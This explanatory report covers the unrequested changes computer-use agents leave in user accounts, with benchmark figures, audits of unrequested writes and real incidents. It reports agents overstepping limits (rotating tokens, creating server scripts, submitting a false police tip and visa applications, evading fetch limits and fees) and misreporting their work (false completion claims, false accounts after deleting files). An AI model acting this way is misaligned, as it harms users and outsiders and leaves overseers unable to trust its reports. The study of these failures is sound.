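# What AI agents leave behind in user accounts when they explore software, and how far it can be undone

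## What exploring agents leave behind in an account

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface, using the same buttons, menus and text fields a person uses. The agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, takes an action such as a click or a keystroke, receives a new screenshot, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. An agent that works only in a browser is usually called a web agent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents one run as a sequence (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. This sequence is the run's trajectory, which can have a handful of steps or hundreds.

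An agent that works in someone's mail, shopping or business account makes some data changes that the user asked for and others that are by-products of its work. These by-products are most likely when the software is new to the agent. General-purpose models have limited knowledge of many specialised programs, but an agent can learn how they work by experimenting. An exploratory session is a run in which an agent tries out an application's controls to learn what they do, either before or during a task.

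Agents can learn to use software better by exploring it. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an explorer that tries ten different actions from a program's opening screen and ten more from each screen that follows, then pursues selected branches to a depth of at most sixteen actions. After a model was trained on the resulting trajectories, its success rate on a benchmark of scientific software rose from 5.9% to 64.1%, above the 59.8% reported for people. *OSExpert* (2026) describes agents that build a set of skills by exploring, and *ScreenSearch* (2026) aims to build a reusable map of an application's screens and of what each action led to. The *OS-Wizard* explorer rejects any proposed action that repeats one already tried from the same screen, so it moves on to controls it has not yet pressed, which is harmless in a virtual machine.

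### Why trying out controls changes data

Much software saves changes without a separate save step. Many mail and document editors store text while the user types, and a switch on a settings page often takes effect as soon as it is clicked. A "New" button may open a menu or immediately create an empty record, and the two kinds of button can look the same.

The screen often does not show which of these has happened. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, divide the state of a desktop into the visible interface, hidden application state such as the clipboard or unsaved edits, files on disk, running processes and the context of the task. A screenshot captures only the visible interface, where a saved file may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) uses the term "state aliasing" for cases where two different histories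 end on the same screen but the same next action produces different results. For example, a paste command inserts whatever an earlier step put on the clipboard. The benchmark contains 800 such pairs from real Android applications. A program that predicts from only the current screen and action must make the same prediction for both cases in a pair, so reading the screen more accurately would not help. An agent can recover the missing information by interacting further, which may mean pressing more buttons.

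Models can also misjudge what a control will do. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Leading models of early 2025 chose the right label less than 60% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the annotators themselves sometimes learned an action's consequences only by carrying it out, so part of the difficulty lies in the interfaces. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) found that most models handled the functions of buttons and other widgets well but struggled to predict the state of the system. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues from how agents are designed, without giving an error rate, that an agent with no separate check on reversibility will press "Confirm Delete" as confidently as "Next".

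### Residue and contamination

Residue is any change that remains in an account after a session and that the user did not ask for. A comparison of the account's data before and after the run is called a state diff. If A₀ is the data at the start, A₁ the data at the end, D(A₀, A₁) the set of differences and G the set of changes the user requested, then the residue is

R = D(A₀, A₁) − G.

Permission to explore does not enlarge G, because a user who lets an agent look around a customer database has not asked it to create a customer record. The definition is narrower than a similar one in research on programming agents. *SWE-Residual* (2026) uses "residual state" for everything an earlier agent left in a code repository, including unfinished work on the task, caches and logs.

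A diff of an account before and after an agent uses it shows changes only in the fields it compares. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) computes diffs for imitation web applications, listing each changed field with its old and new values. It leaves out fields such as the time a user last viewed an item, so that viewing alone does not clutter the result. That is sensible for scoring tasks, but in a shopping account it would hide part of what the agent left behind. Any diff of this kind also misses a switch that the agent turned off and on again, even if a message failed to go out while it was off. In a live account, the diff also includes incoming mail and other people's edits, which someone has to separate from the agent's changes.

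Account data come in two forms. Explicit state is data that the user can see and edit, such as drafts, records, settings and cart items. Derived state is data that the service computes from activity, such as a recommendation profile, and the user usually cannot edit it directly. For example, a list of recently viewed products is explicit state if the service displays it and allows deletions, while an estimate of the user's tastes based on that list is derived state.

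Contamination is residue that changes what a later person, agent or algorithm sees, infers or does. A duplicate customer record is residue from the moment it exists, and it becomes contamination when a colleague logs a complaint under the wrong copy, which may happen much later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents' stored memories and files, which can have no influence until a later operation retrieves them.

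### The kinds of residue

Drafts are the easiest trace for an agent to leave. An agent that opens a message window and types a few words to see what the toolbar does may leave a saved draft without pressing "Save". The risk scheme of Zheng and colleagues counts typing a review without submitting it as safe, but this is true only if the site discards unsubmitted text. Normally only the account's owner can see a draft, but in a shared mailbox or document, colleagues can see it too. A draft may go unnoticed until someone opens the drafts folder, possibly years later.

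Exploring agents can leave behind new customer records, calendar entries, tasks, folders and support tickets. They usually create these by pressing "Save" or "Create" to find out which fields a form requires. Pillai and colleagues point out that the next screenshot may arrive late or show an old state, and an agent that sees no confirmation may press the button again, creating a duplicate. Everyone with access to the database can see these records. People tend to notice a nonsense entry quickly, but a plausible duplicate can go unnoticed until two colleagues find that they have been updating different copies.

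Changing a preference often takes only one click on a switch. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists an unsubmitted checkbox among the actions that a user can reverse completely, but a switch that takes effect immediately has no unsubmitted stage. The new value appears on a settings page that the owner seldom opens, or that only an administrator can reach. Although a changed display language is obvious at the next login, the owner may not notice a disabled notification until a deadline has passed.

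An agent can start a subscription or trial by clicking a button such as "Try it free", which can look like an ordinary link to a new feature. If the service already has a payment card on file, one or two clicks may be enough. Rosset and colleagues name enrolment in unrequested services as a side effect that a checklist written before the task cannot anticipate, and their checking system reviews the agent's trajectory separately to find such cases. The account's owner and whoever handles billing can see the subscription, but if nobody reads the confirmation email, they may not notice it until the first charge.

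An exploring agent sometimes has to add a product to a cart to see the delivery options or the layout of the checkout. The retailer and anyone who shares the account can see the cart. The buyer usually notices the items at the next purchase, but could pay for them without checking. Zheng and colleagues rate adding an item to a cart as low-risk, along with changing a language preference, because the consequences are minor, reversible and confined to the user. A safeguard that stops only high-risk actions would allow both.

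An agent can add to an account's viewing, search and shopping histories just by opening a page or running a search, even if it makes no mistakes. Where the service displays these entries, the owner and other household members who use the same login can see them. The service's algorithms also use them to select recommendations and advertising, and the effects can outlast the session. Of everything an agent leaves behind, these entries probably go unnoticed longest, because each one looks like something the owner might have done.

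How often agents leave such things is a question for benchmarks and audits of trajectories.

### A hypothetical session

In an invented case, the owner of a small repair shop uses one online platform for mail, customer records and supply orders. The owner asks an agent to learn the platform and then correct one customer's phone number.

An agent that corrects a phone number and reports success may have left other traces in the account while exploring. For example, it might open a new message, type two words to see the formatting options and close the window. It might save a "New customer" form with the name of an existing customer, or turn off "Overdue-invoice alerts" by clicking the label as if it led to a submenu. Clicking "Explore reports" might start a free trial. In the supplies shop, the agent might put two products in the cart to find the delivery options and open forty product pages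 while working out the filters.

| Part of the account | Before | After | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's phone number | Out of date | Corrected | Yes |
| Email drafts | None | One autosaved draft | No |
| Customer records | 212 | 213, with one customer entered twice | No |
| Overdue-invoice alerts | On | Off | No |
| Subscriptions | Basic plan | Basic plan and a 14-day reports trial that will renew for a fee | No |
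| Shopping cart | Empty | Two products | No |
| Product viewing history | 6 views | 46 views | No |

The diff has seven entries, and six of them are residue. Anything the shop's software infers from the forty new views is additional derived state, which the owner has no page to inspect. A typical automatic check would pass this run. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its checks confirm that the requested state exists at the end, but not that nothing else changed.

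### Restoring an earlier state

The six items differ in how far anyone can reverse them, whether through undo, version history or a checkpoint. Undo reverses the latest action or actions in an application, often only for a limited time. Version history stores earlier versions of a document or record so that a user can restore one. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state to which the system can later return. Liu and colleagues, for example, save snapshots of the whole virtual machine at promising screens so that their explorer can go back and take another branch.

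Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state by restoring a checkpoint, running compensating actions, or both. A compensating action, such as deleting a duplicate customer record, cancels the effect of an earlier action. An external effect, such as a sent email or a payment, is a change that has reached a party or system outside the control of whoever is rolling back.

Reversing a change can fail to restore the earlier state exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. In one of the paper's database experiments, deleting a newly created table left an empty internal bookkeeping table behind. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a developer can always cut an agent's context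 back to an earlier point, while changes in the outside world are only partly reversible. After such a cut, the agent can have no record of a session whose effects remain in the user's account.

### Why test sites stay clean

Researchers mostly avoid leftover changes by resetting the software. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a common framework for testing web agents. Some of its test collections run on private copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites, and a step called backend preparation restores those copies to their initial state before the next agent starts. For example, if the previous agent rewrote a user's profile text, this step restores the old text.

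If applications are reset only between agents, one task can still affect the next within a single agent's run. BrowserGym therefore prescribes an order for some tasks, which limits how many can run at once. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) criticises older benchmarks because changes from one task persist and can contaminate later results. It returns its own 20 applications to a fixed starting state before every task.

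Wang and colleagues found live websites unsuitable for training because researchers cannot inspect or reset their state by program, so they built 94 imitation applications instead. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) send agents to 144 live sites but block the final request that would complete each order, booking or application. Page loads, searches and form-filling before that point still reach the site. A person must also mark the final request in advance, which nobody can do for an agent that is pressing buttons to discover what they do. Zhang and colleagues state that the method does not make arbitrary browsing free of side effects, and they exclude tasks with uncontrolled changes to account settings. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their own exploration of mobile apps, used controlled devices and test accounts,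 and warns of unintended changes outside such settings.

The repair shop's owner has no button that restores the whole account to its state before the session. Such a button would also erase the mail, orders and colleagues' edits since then.

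## Benchmarks and trace audits of unrequested changes

Published counts of unrequested changes range from under 1% of runs to about 15%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and which tasks they set. One of the lowest counts comes from *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, a paper by researchers at the software company ServiceNow. They gave agents 729 tasks on test copies of three business platforms: ServiceNow's own IT support system, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for general business records. Four models from early 2026 did the tasks in three ways. A terminal agent wrote commands that sent requests straight to the platform's programming interface (API), a tool-use agent chose from a fixed list of prepared operations, and a web agent clicked through pages in a browser. The researchers examined every request that could change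 data in 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 tool-use runs.

### The ServiceNow audit

The researchers counted unrequested writes only in tasks that asked for nothing but information, where any write is unrequested, because in other tasks it is often hard to tell whether a write was part of the job. The terminal agent made an unrequested write in 9 of 465 runs (1.9%) and the tool-use agent in 2 of 466 (0.4%). Each total pools runs of the four models on only about 116 different tasks. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the terminal agent would be about 1% to 3.6%, but they are not fully independent, because one awkward task can lead several models to make an unrequested write.

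In one such task, the agent only had to read the user's RSS feed token, a secret string that lets a news reader fetch that user's private GitLab feed. Three of the four models tried to rotate the token instead, replacing it with a new one. Rotation would have given the agent a token to report, but any news reader set up with the old one would have stopped receiving updates. The owner of a real account might take weeks to notice, and would have little reason to suspect an agent whose job was to look something up.

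Duplicates were also rare. The researchers looked for them in 200 runs of ServiceNow tasks that each asked for a single new record. The terminal agent left two records in the same table in two of these runs, and the tool-use agent did so in none. The researchers consider this too few to estimate a rate. In one case, the agent created PRB0040003 and PRB0040004 for one requested problem report. The automatic check still scored that run as a success because it only tests whether a matching record exists.

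These counts are small compared with the number of write requests the agents sent. The terminal agent sent write requests on 73.0% of its tasks, against 47.4% for the tool-use agent, and averaged 3.30 writes per task against 1.23. The researchers attribute the terminal agent's higher numbers to retries rather than exploration. It sent two or more writes to the same API address on 61.8% of its tasks, and the platforms refused 31% of its attempts, against 2% for the tool-use agent.

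Retries and exploration are harder to separate than this suggests. An agent that submits a record, reads the error message and resubmits with another field filled in is learning what the form requires. When the researchers let agents keep notes between tasks, the agents mostly recorded field names, accepted values and pitfalls they had found by trial and error. The platforms' own validation rejected nearly a third of the terminal agent's attempts, and a rejected request normally changes nothing. An API can also let an agent explore without writing any data. In one variant of the experiment, a planning model working on ERPNext spent much of its effort querying the definitions of record types and checking existing records before it drew up a plan. An agent in a browser often has no such definitions to consult and has to open the form and try it.

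The tool-use agent's lower figures are not evidence that it was more careful. On 12 ServiceNow tasks where none of its prepared operations could reach the data, it created a script include, which is stored code that runs on the platform's server with the privileges of the agent's login. The audit found writes on only two of its information-only tasks, so at least ten of the 12 tasks were of other kinds, where the only unrequested writes the audit counted were duplicates. The 0.4% therefore leaves out most of these scripts, which were the least expected things the agent did.

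The researchers excluded the web agent from the audit because its trajectories contain clicks, and a click that submits a form looks the same as one that opens a menu. Terminal trajectories contain the requests themselves, which identify each write and its target. Excluding the web agent leaves a serious gap, because there is no count of unrequested changes by agents that explore graphical software. Comparing the platform's state before and after each run would avoid this problem and also catch changes that no request names. The audit shows what an agent sent and how the platform answered, but not the platform's final state, and on a system with automatic business rules one write can trigger several more. The researchers expect unrequested changes to matter more in such systems than in their own single-platform tasks, where a stray write affects one record.

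### Expert labels and automated judges

A person watching a browser session can often tell which click saved something. In AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 web agent trajectories and recorded whether each agent succeeded, caused unintended side effects or repeated actions needlessly. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, all far behind current models. Rosset and colleagues re-examined the collection and found that 707 of the runs had exceeded their step budget.

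*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports side effects in 19 of 292 test trajectories from part of the collection, or 6.5% (95% interval roughly 4% to 10%). The trajectories came from three groups of test sites and exclude those where the expert was unsure. The rate is several times that of the ServiceNow audit, but it covers every kind of task, not just requests for information, and the agents succeeded only 32% of the time. Weak agents may wander more and leave more behind, but they may also get stuck before reaching anything they could change, so it is unclear whether the rate has since risen or fallen.

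Having experts review every run is too expensive, so Lù and colleagues also tested language models as judges. One judge predicted success, side effects and repetition in a single answer. According to Rosset and colleagues, no judge in the study exceeded 70% precision, which is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct.

Newer judges still have difficulty with side effects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as

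F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

so that a judge needs both to score well. The language models that it tested as judges reached 27–34% on side effects, while the judges scored 84–90% on needless repetition. Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions, never put the probability of a side effect above 0.425. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it therefore flagged nothing, and it was still right about 93.5% of the trajectories, because that is how many had no side effect. Accuracy alone is a poor measure for events this rare. The judges also worked from page text cut to 12,000 characters, without screenshots, so some of the changes may have been out of their view.

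*AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges that are agents themselves and can inspect a long computer-use run step by step. The benchmark contains 273 critical mistakes, 232 bad side effects and 339 misunderstandings of the task. For five of the ten judges, the table gives the percentage of each kind that the judge found and categorized correctly.

| Judge | Critical mistakes | Bad side effects | Misunderstandings |
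|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7 | 24.1 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 12.1 | 71.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.6 | 8.6 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 7.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest side-effect recall of the ten judges, and eight of the ten stayed below 10%. A judge that noticed an extra record but labeled it a critical mistake earns no credit, so these numbers combine failures to notice side effects with failures to classify them correctly. The classification matters to account owners because they will run the task again if told that the agent misunderstood it, but will look for something to clean up if told about a side effect.

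Some benchmarks do not separate failing a task from causing unrequested changes. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), human annotators marked 139 desktop trajectories as successful and 133 as failed. A run counted as successful only if it met the instruction and caused no unintended change that someone would have to correct. This is a better definition of success than the one in most automatic checks, but the success label alone does not show whether a failed run missed its goal or reached it and caused such a change. The definition also does not cover changes that need no correction, such as forty extra entries in a viewing history.

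### A separate pass for side effects

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, built their Universal Verifier around a rubric, a list of scored criteria that a language model writes from the task description before it sees the run. Writing the rubric first prevents the model from inventing criteria that suit whatever the agent did. But no sensible rubric for comparing two shipping prices would include an item for leaving the cart unchanged.

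The verifier therefore handles side effects late in the process. It first scores each screenshot for relevance to each criterion, then uses the most relevant ones to score the rubric. A further model call looks for actions that the user did not ask for, that had material consequences, and that no criterion has already penalised. Any it finds are added to the rubric. In the researchers' example, the user asked the agent to compare Amazon's and AutoZone's shipping options and delivery times for a coolant sensor. The agent also put the sensor in a cart, which the further call detected.

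The verifier gives each run an outcome and a process score. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and an unrequested side effect almost always makes it a no. The process score measures how well the agent worked, from 0 to 1, and a side effect lowers it only in proportion to its seriousness. Researchers can use the process score to judge whether an agent can do the job, while the outcome is closer to what an account owner would care about.

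Rosset and colleagues ran the verifier on two agents, one using GPT-5 and the other Fara-7B, a much smaller model, across three collections of web tasks. Side effects were among the rarest errors. The rate per trajectory was 0.002 on one collection and 0.007 on another, and on the third it was 0.010 for Fara-7B and 0.020 for GPT-5. These rates imply about two dozen side effects in nearly 3,000 trajectories. Hallucinations occurred between 0.4 and 1.1 times per trajectory. GPT-5 made fewer errors than Fara-7B in most categories but had twice its rate of side effects on the third collection. This could be chance, since the difference is about twelve cases against six, or a stronger agent may get far enough into a site to change something.

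These low rates are trustworthy only if the extra pass misses few side effects, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for that pass alone. It reports how well the whole verdict agrees with human annotators. On the outcome, Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.64 on one set of runs and 0.58 on another, where two human annotators agreed with each other about as well. But a verifier could reach those values while missing most side effects, because so few verdicts depend on them.

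Human labels have the same weakness to some degree. After annotators read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. When an expert at Microsoft reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful, 8 looked like failures under the stricter guidelines. These corrections concern success in general, not side effects, but people who overlook a wrong final answer will probably also overlook a setting that changed along the way. The 6.5% is therefore more likely too low than too high.

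### Checks that nothing else changed

In a test environment, researchers can avoid judges altogether by comparing the data directly. With D for the state diff and G for the requested changes, an ordinary check passes a run if G ⊆ D, which means that every requested change is present. A stricter check adds a second condition,

D ⊆ G ∪ N,

where N is a list of incidental changes that the researchers accept, such as updated timestamps. A run that creates two problem records where the task asked for one satisfies the first condition and fails the second.

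AppWorld, a 2024 environment by Trivedi and colleagues in which coding agents operate simulated apps, checks for unintended changes as well as intended ones. AutomationBench, which Shepard and Salimans published in 2026, uses negative assertions, which are tests that pass only if a particular change did not happen. The ServiceNow researchers name both as examples of what their own checks lack. A negative assertion is easy to write and understand, but it catches only a change that somebody anticipated, and an exploring agent is likely to do something that nobody anticipated. A comparison of all the data can catch unanticipated changes, though someone still has to decide what belongs in N. The check fails good runs over trivial changes if N is too short, and misses real residue if N is too long. Both designs can also be implemented incorrectly, and *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld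 and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) is concerned with such gaps.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 tasks in a simulated office, each with an explicit boundary around what the user has authorised. A fixed program, rather than a language model, decides whether a run crossed that boundary. Across 11 frontier models, 15.2% of runs made an unauthorised change. The figure was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal, so an owner who checks only that the task was done would miss an unauthorised change in about one in eight successful runs.

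These percentages are far above the ServiceNow ones, partly because SABENCH's tasks contain traps. Its highest rates come from ambiguous instructions, where the agent has to guess which of several records the user means, and a careful person might sometimes guess wrong too. Traps with clear instructions still produced unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs. Errors were more frequent where one piece of data depended on another or where an action in one tool affected a second. Ordinary accounts have many such links. Cancelling a calendar entry, for example, may also notify the guests.

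The figures also differ partly because the studies cover different runs. The ServiceNow researchers counted only unrequested writes on information-only tasks and duplicates on form-creation tasks. SABENCH checks every run against its boundary, including those where the agent has good reason to write but writes too much. Most work in a real account does give the agent good reason to write. For set tasks in office software, a reasonable guess is a figure between the two, nearer the lower one when the request is simple and the records are tidy.

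### Harm that researchers provoked

Percentages are much higher in work that searches for failures. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary instructions, with no attacker involved, can lead agents into unsafe actions. In one case, the user asks for a restricted account on a computer that people log in to remotely. The agent switches on password login for the whole machine, which weakens the security of every other account on it. The user had asked for a different change to the same settings file.

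AutoElicit starts with a harmless task from OSWorld, a standard collection of desktop tasks. A language model proposes a plausible harm that could occur during the task and slightly rewords the instruction to make it more likely. The agent runs the reworded task, an automatic evaluator examines the agent's actions, and the model uses the result to revise the wording and try again, under rules that keep the instruction realistic and benign. Across 361 such starting points, the researchers elicited harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of those involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. Human reviewers confirmed 117 of the successful rewordings, many of which also worked on other companies' agents.

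Neither percentage is a base rate, meaning the frequency of harm in normal use. The denominator is starting points, not runs, and each starting point gets repeated attempts. If a single attempt leads to harm with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 40%. AutoElicit does better than this because it bases each new wording on the result of the last and starts from tasks where the model has already identified a plausible harm. These conditions are very different from those of a user who types one instruction once.

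Jones and colleagues' definition of harm, on the other hand, would exclude most of what an exploring agent leaves in an account, even if it happened on every run. They count only unsafe actions that the agent pursued deliberately, judging by its written reasoning. They exclude general mistakes, and give the example of clicking "Delete" instead of "Save" after misreading the screen. A leftover draft would not count either, because it is not unsafe. Their results do establish that a small ambiguity in an honest request can be enough to cause a serious change, and that this is not limited to one company's model.

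### Exploration without a set task

The agents in all of these studies had a task to finish, whereas an agent that explores an application beforehand has none, so everything it changes is residue. The nearest equivalent is the information-only task, where the terminal agent wrote data in 1.9% of runs. But an agent looking for a feed token can stop once it finds one, while an explorer like the one Liu and colleagues built keeps trying controls it has not yet pressed and reaches more of them the longer it runs.

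A useful study of such sessions would report changes per control tried rather than a rate per run. It would sort the changes by type and identify them by comparing the whole account before and after. Suppose that one new control in fifty saves a change as soon as the agent presses it. This number is invented, but it is not extreme for software that saves automatically. An agent that tries 200 controls will then leave four changes on average, and the chance that it leaves none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. Nearly every long session would count as a run with side effects, so the percentage of such runs would not distinguish careful agents from careless ones. Terminal agents could serve as a comparison group, since they can read the definitions of records before they write any.

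Even that study would miss derived state unless the researchers had access to the service's internal data. The ServiceNow audit covers requests that change data, and opening a page is a read request. AgentRewardBench's experts judged what they could see in a trajectory, and a shift in a recommendation profile does not appear on the screen. State checks in simulated apps compare the records the simulation stores, which may not include anything like the profile a commercial shop builds from a customer's visits. None of these counts would include whatever a shop's software inferred from the repair-shop owner's forty extra product views.

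## Reported incidents and long-running deployments

Outside test environments, people seldom compare an account's data before and after an agent's run. Evidence about what agents leave in real files, accounts and websites comes from users who noticed damage and complained, from companies that searched their own logs, and from a public project whose agents keep the same email accounts for months. In most of these cases the agent was working on a task when something went wrong, and few involve exploration as such.

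### Damage to files

The largest collection of reports, gathered by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files on users' own computers between February 2024 and March 2026. Most of the agents were coding agents. GitHub issues, which are public bug reports filed by developers, made up 205 of the reports. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

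The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. They classed 158 reports as incidents, which involved confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, which demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The other 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated effect, so the impact analysis covers only the 207 incidents and exploits.

Writes made up 44% of cases, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. In the writes that the researchers describe, agents damaged existing content, for example by replacing source code with placeholders, emptying files or overwriting real content with invented data. In 42% of the reports the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as passwords and keys (13%). One agent corrupted and then deleted a settings file while installing a program that would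 connect the agent to outside tools. The user lost every server configuration and access token in the file.

The researchers also recorded what happened afterwards, leaving out reports that did not contain the answer.

| | Outcome | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| | Recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| | Gave a false account | 11% |
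| User's awareness | Noticed immediately | 83% |
| | Noticed later | 10% |
| | Never noticed | 8% |
| Recovery | Easy | 31% |
| | Possible with substantial effort | 29% |
| | Partial permanent loss | 17% |
| | Total permanent loss | 23% |

The 83% is probably too high as an estimate for all such harm, because people who never notice a change cannot report it. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the affected user stayed unaware, and these typically involved silent theft of credentials. The 40% for permanent loss may also be too high, because a developer who can restore a file with one command has less reason to complain than one who has lost a week's work.

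Some of these files resemble account data. A settings file serves the same purpose as a settings page, and one agent destroyed documents in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. But a single typed command can erase a whole drive, while a web page usually deletes one record at a time and often asks for confirmation first. The share of deletions is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a mail or shopping account. The recovery figures do not apply there either, because they depend on tools such as Git, which many developers use to keep old versions of their code. A web shop does not offer its customers such tools.

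The failure to recognise changes probably carries over to online accounts and may be worse there. A folder's owner can list every file and compare the list with a backup, but an account's owner sees only the pages that the service provides.

Complaints about files are a particularly poor guide to what agents add, because an unneeded extra file rarely causes a developer enough trouble to justify a bug report. Yet additions such as drafts, duplicate records and cart items make up much of what an exploring agent is likely to leave in an account.

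### Forms on other people's websites

The reported case closest to exploration happened on July 18, 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. An agent doing this works out what a visitor might do on an unfamiliar page and then does it. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

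Anthropic notified the police on October 7, CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). By then, the false tip had been in the site's records for 81 days. The police had not known about it, but they then found it marked as spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The tip left residue in the records but did not contaminate an investigation, because no investigator acted on it. A more convincing tip might have wasted a detective's time or misdirected an inquiry.

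An Anthropic test model also submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August, according to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The model used the public form on the department's website and did not break into any system. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic reported them on October 8, about five months after the first.

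Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such behaviour by Claude into four categories: submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using URL-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. The submitted forms are the clearest leftovers. A shortened link also leaves a trivial record with the company that issues it, and commands run on a server may or may not change anything there. Anthropic did not name the organisations and described the real-world impact of the cases it had identified as minimal.

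Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The published description of the Philadelphia tip suggests a simpler cause. The model had to make up a task for a page and perform it, and sending a tip is the obvious task on a page with a tip form. The tip still counts as residue because no user wanted it.

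In another case Fortune mentions, the model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. *ClawBench* intercepts the final request outside the model's control, which is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to stop. Anthropic has since gone further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects outside websites from these tests, but someone who wants an agent to use an online account can't cut its web access.

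### Agents with accounts of their own

The non-profit Sage started the AI Village in April 2025 with four agents and the goal of raising as much money for charity as possible. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own Linux computer, full internet access and a Google workspace, and all of them share a group chat. The organisers set a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks. Over nine months the agents pursued 16 goals, each for 20 to 80 hours. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the village later had more than 15 agents, and they rarely leave. Their mail and documents can therefore accumulate across many unrelated projects.

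Gemini 3 Pro took a requested change too far when, with the goal of reaching "inbox zero" (an empty inbox), it archived every email at once. Archiving deletes nothing, but an inbox also shows which emails still need an answer, and that is hard to reconstruct once everything is archived. In a person's mailbox, the damage might go unnoticed until somebody asked why they had received no reply.

In another episode, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking, and for two weeks it treated the failures as evidence that it was trapped. Its false belief about how the interface worked then led it to publish a public post that nobody had requested, "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". An exploring agent forms many beliefs of this kind, although it will seldom act on them so conspicuously.

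The agents' email has also reached people outside the project. According to a summary on AI Digest's page for the Village, they sent more than 120 marketing emails to promote a daily puzzle game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, and the page warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The programmer Rob Pike received an AI-generated email thanking him for his contributions to computing, signed "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village". Pike was angry, and Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, investigated how it had happened. Deleting the agent's copy of the email would not have removed it from Pike's mailbox.

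These observations apply only partly to personal accounts. The Village agents own their accounts, so no person's earlier settings or half-written letters are at risk, and goals such as fundraising or promoting a game encourage agents to contact strangers. Broad goals also make it hard to say which changes were requested. An instruction to make a game popular arguably covers sending 120 emails. The project's length is a great advantage. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the daily runs as an outside observer, which is rarely possible with agents in private accounts. The surprising anecdotes leave a gap that a month-by-month inventory of each workspace's drafts, duplicate documents and settings would help fill.

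### Finding the changes and cleaning up

Agents often give unreliable reports of what they did. In one of the file reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and immediately declared that no problems had occurred. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, which covers one day in the AI Village project, describes a milder case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked on its own blog for a reader's comment that was on another agent's blog. Thirteen minutes after announcing that it would reply, it posted a notice in the group chat headed "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION DISCOVERED". If an owner relies on such an agent to list its changes, the list may be wrong and may also name the wrong user account.

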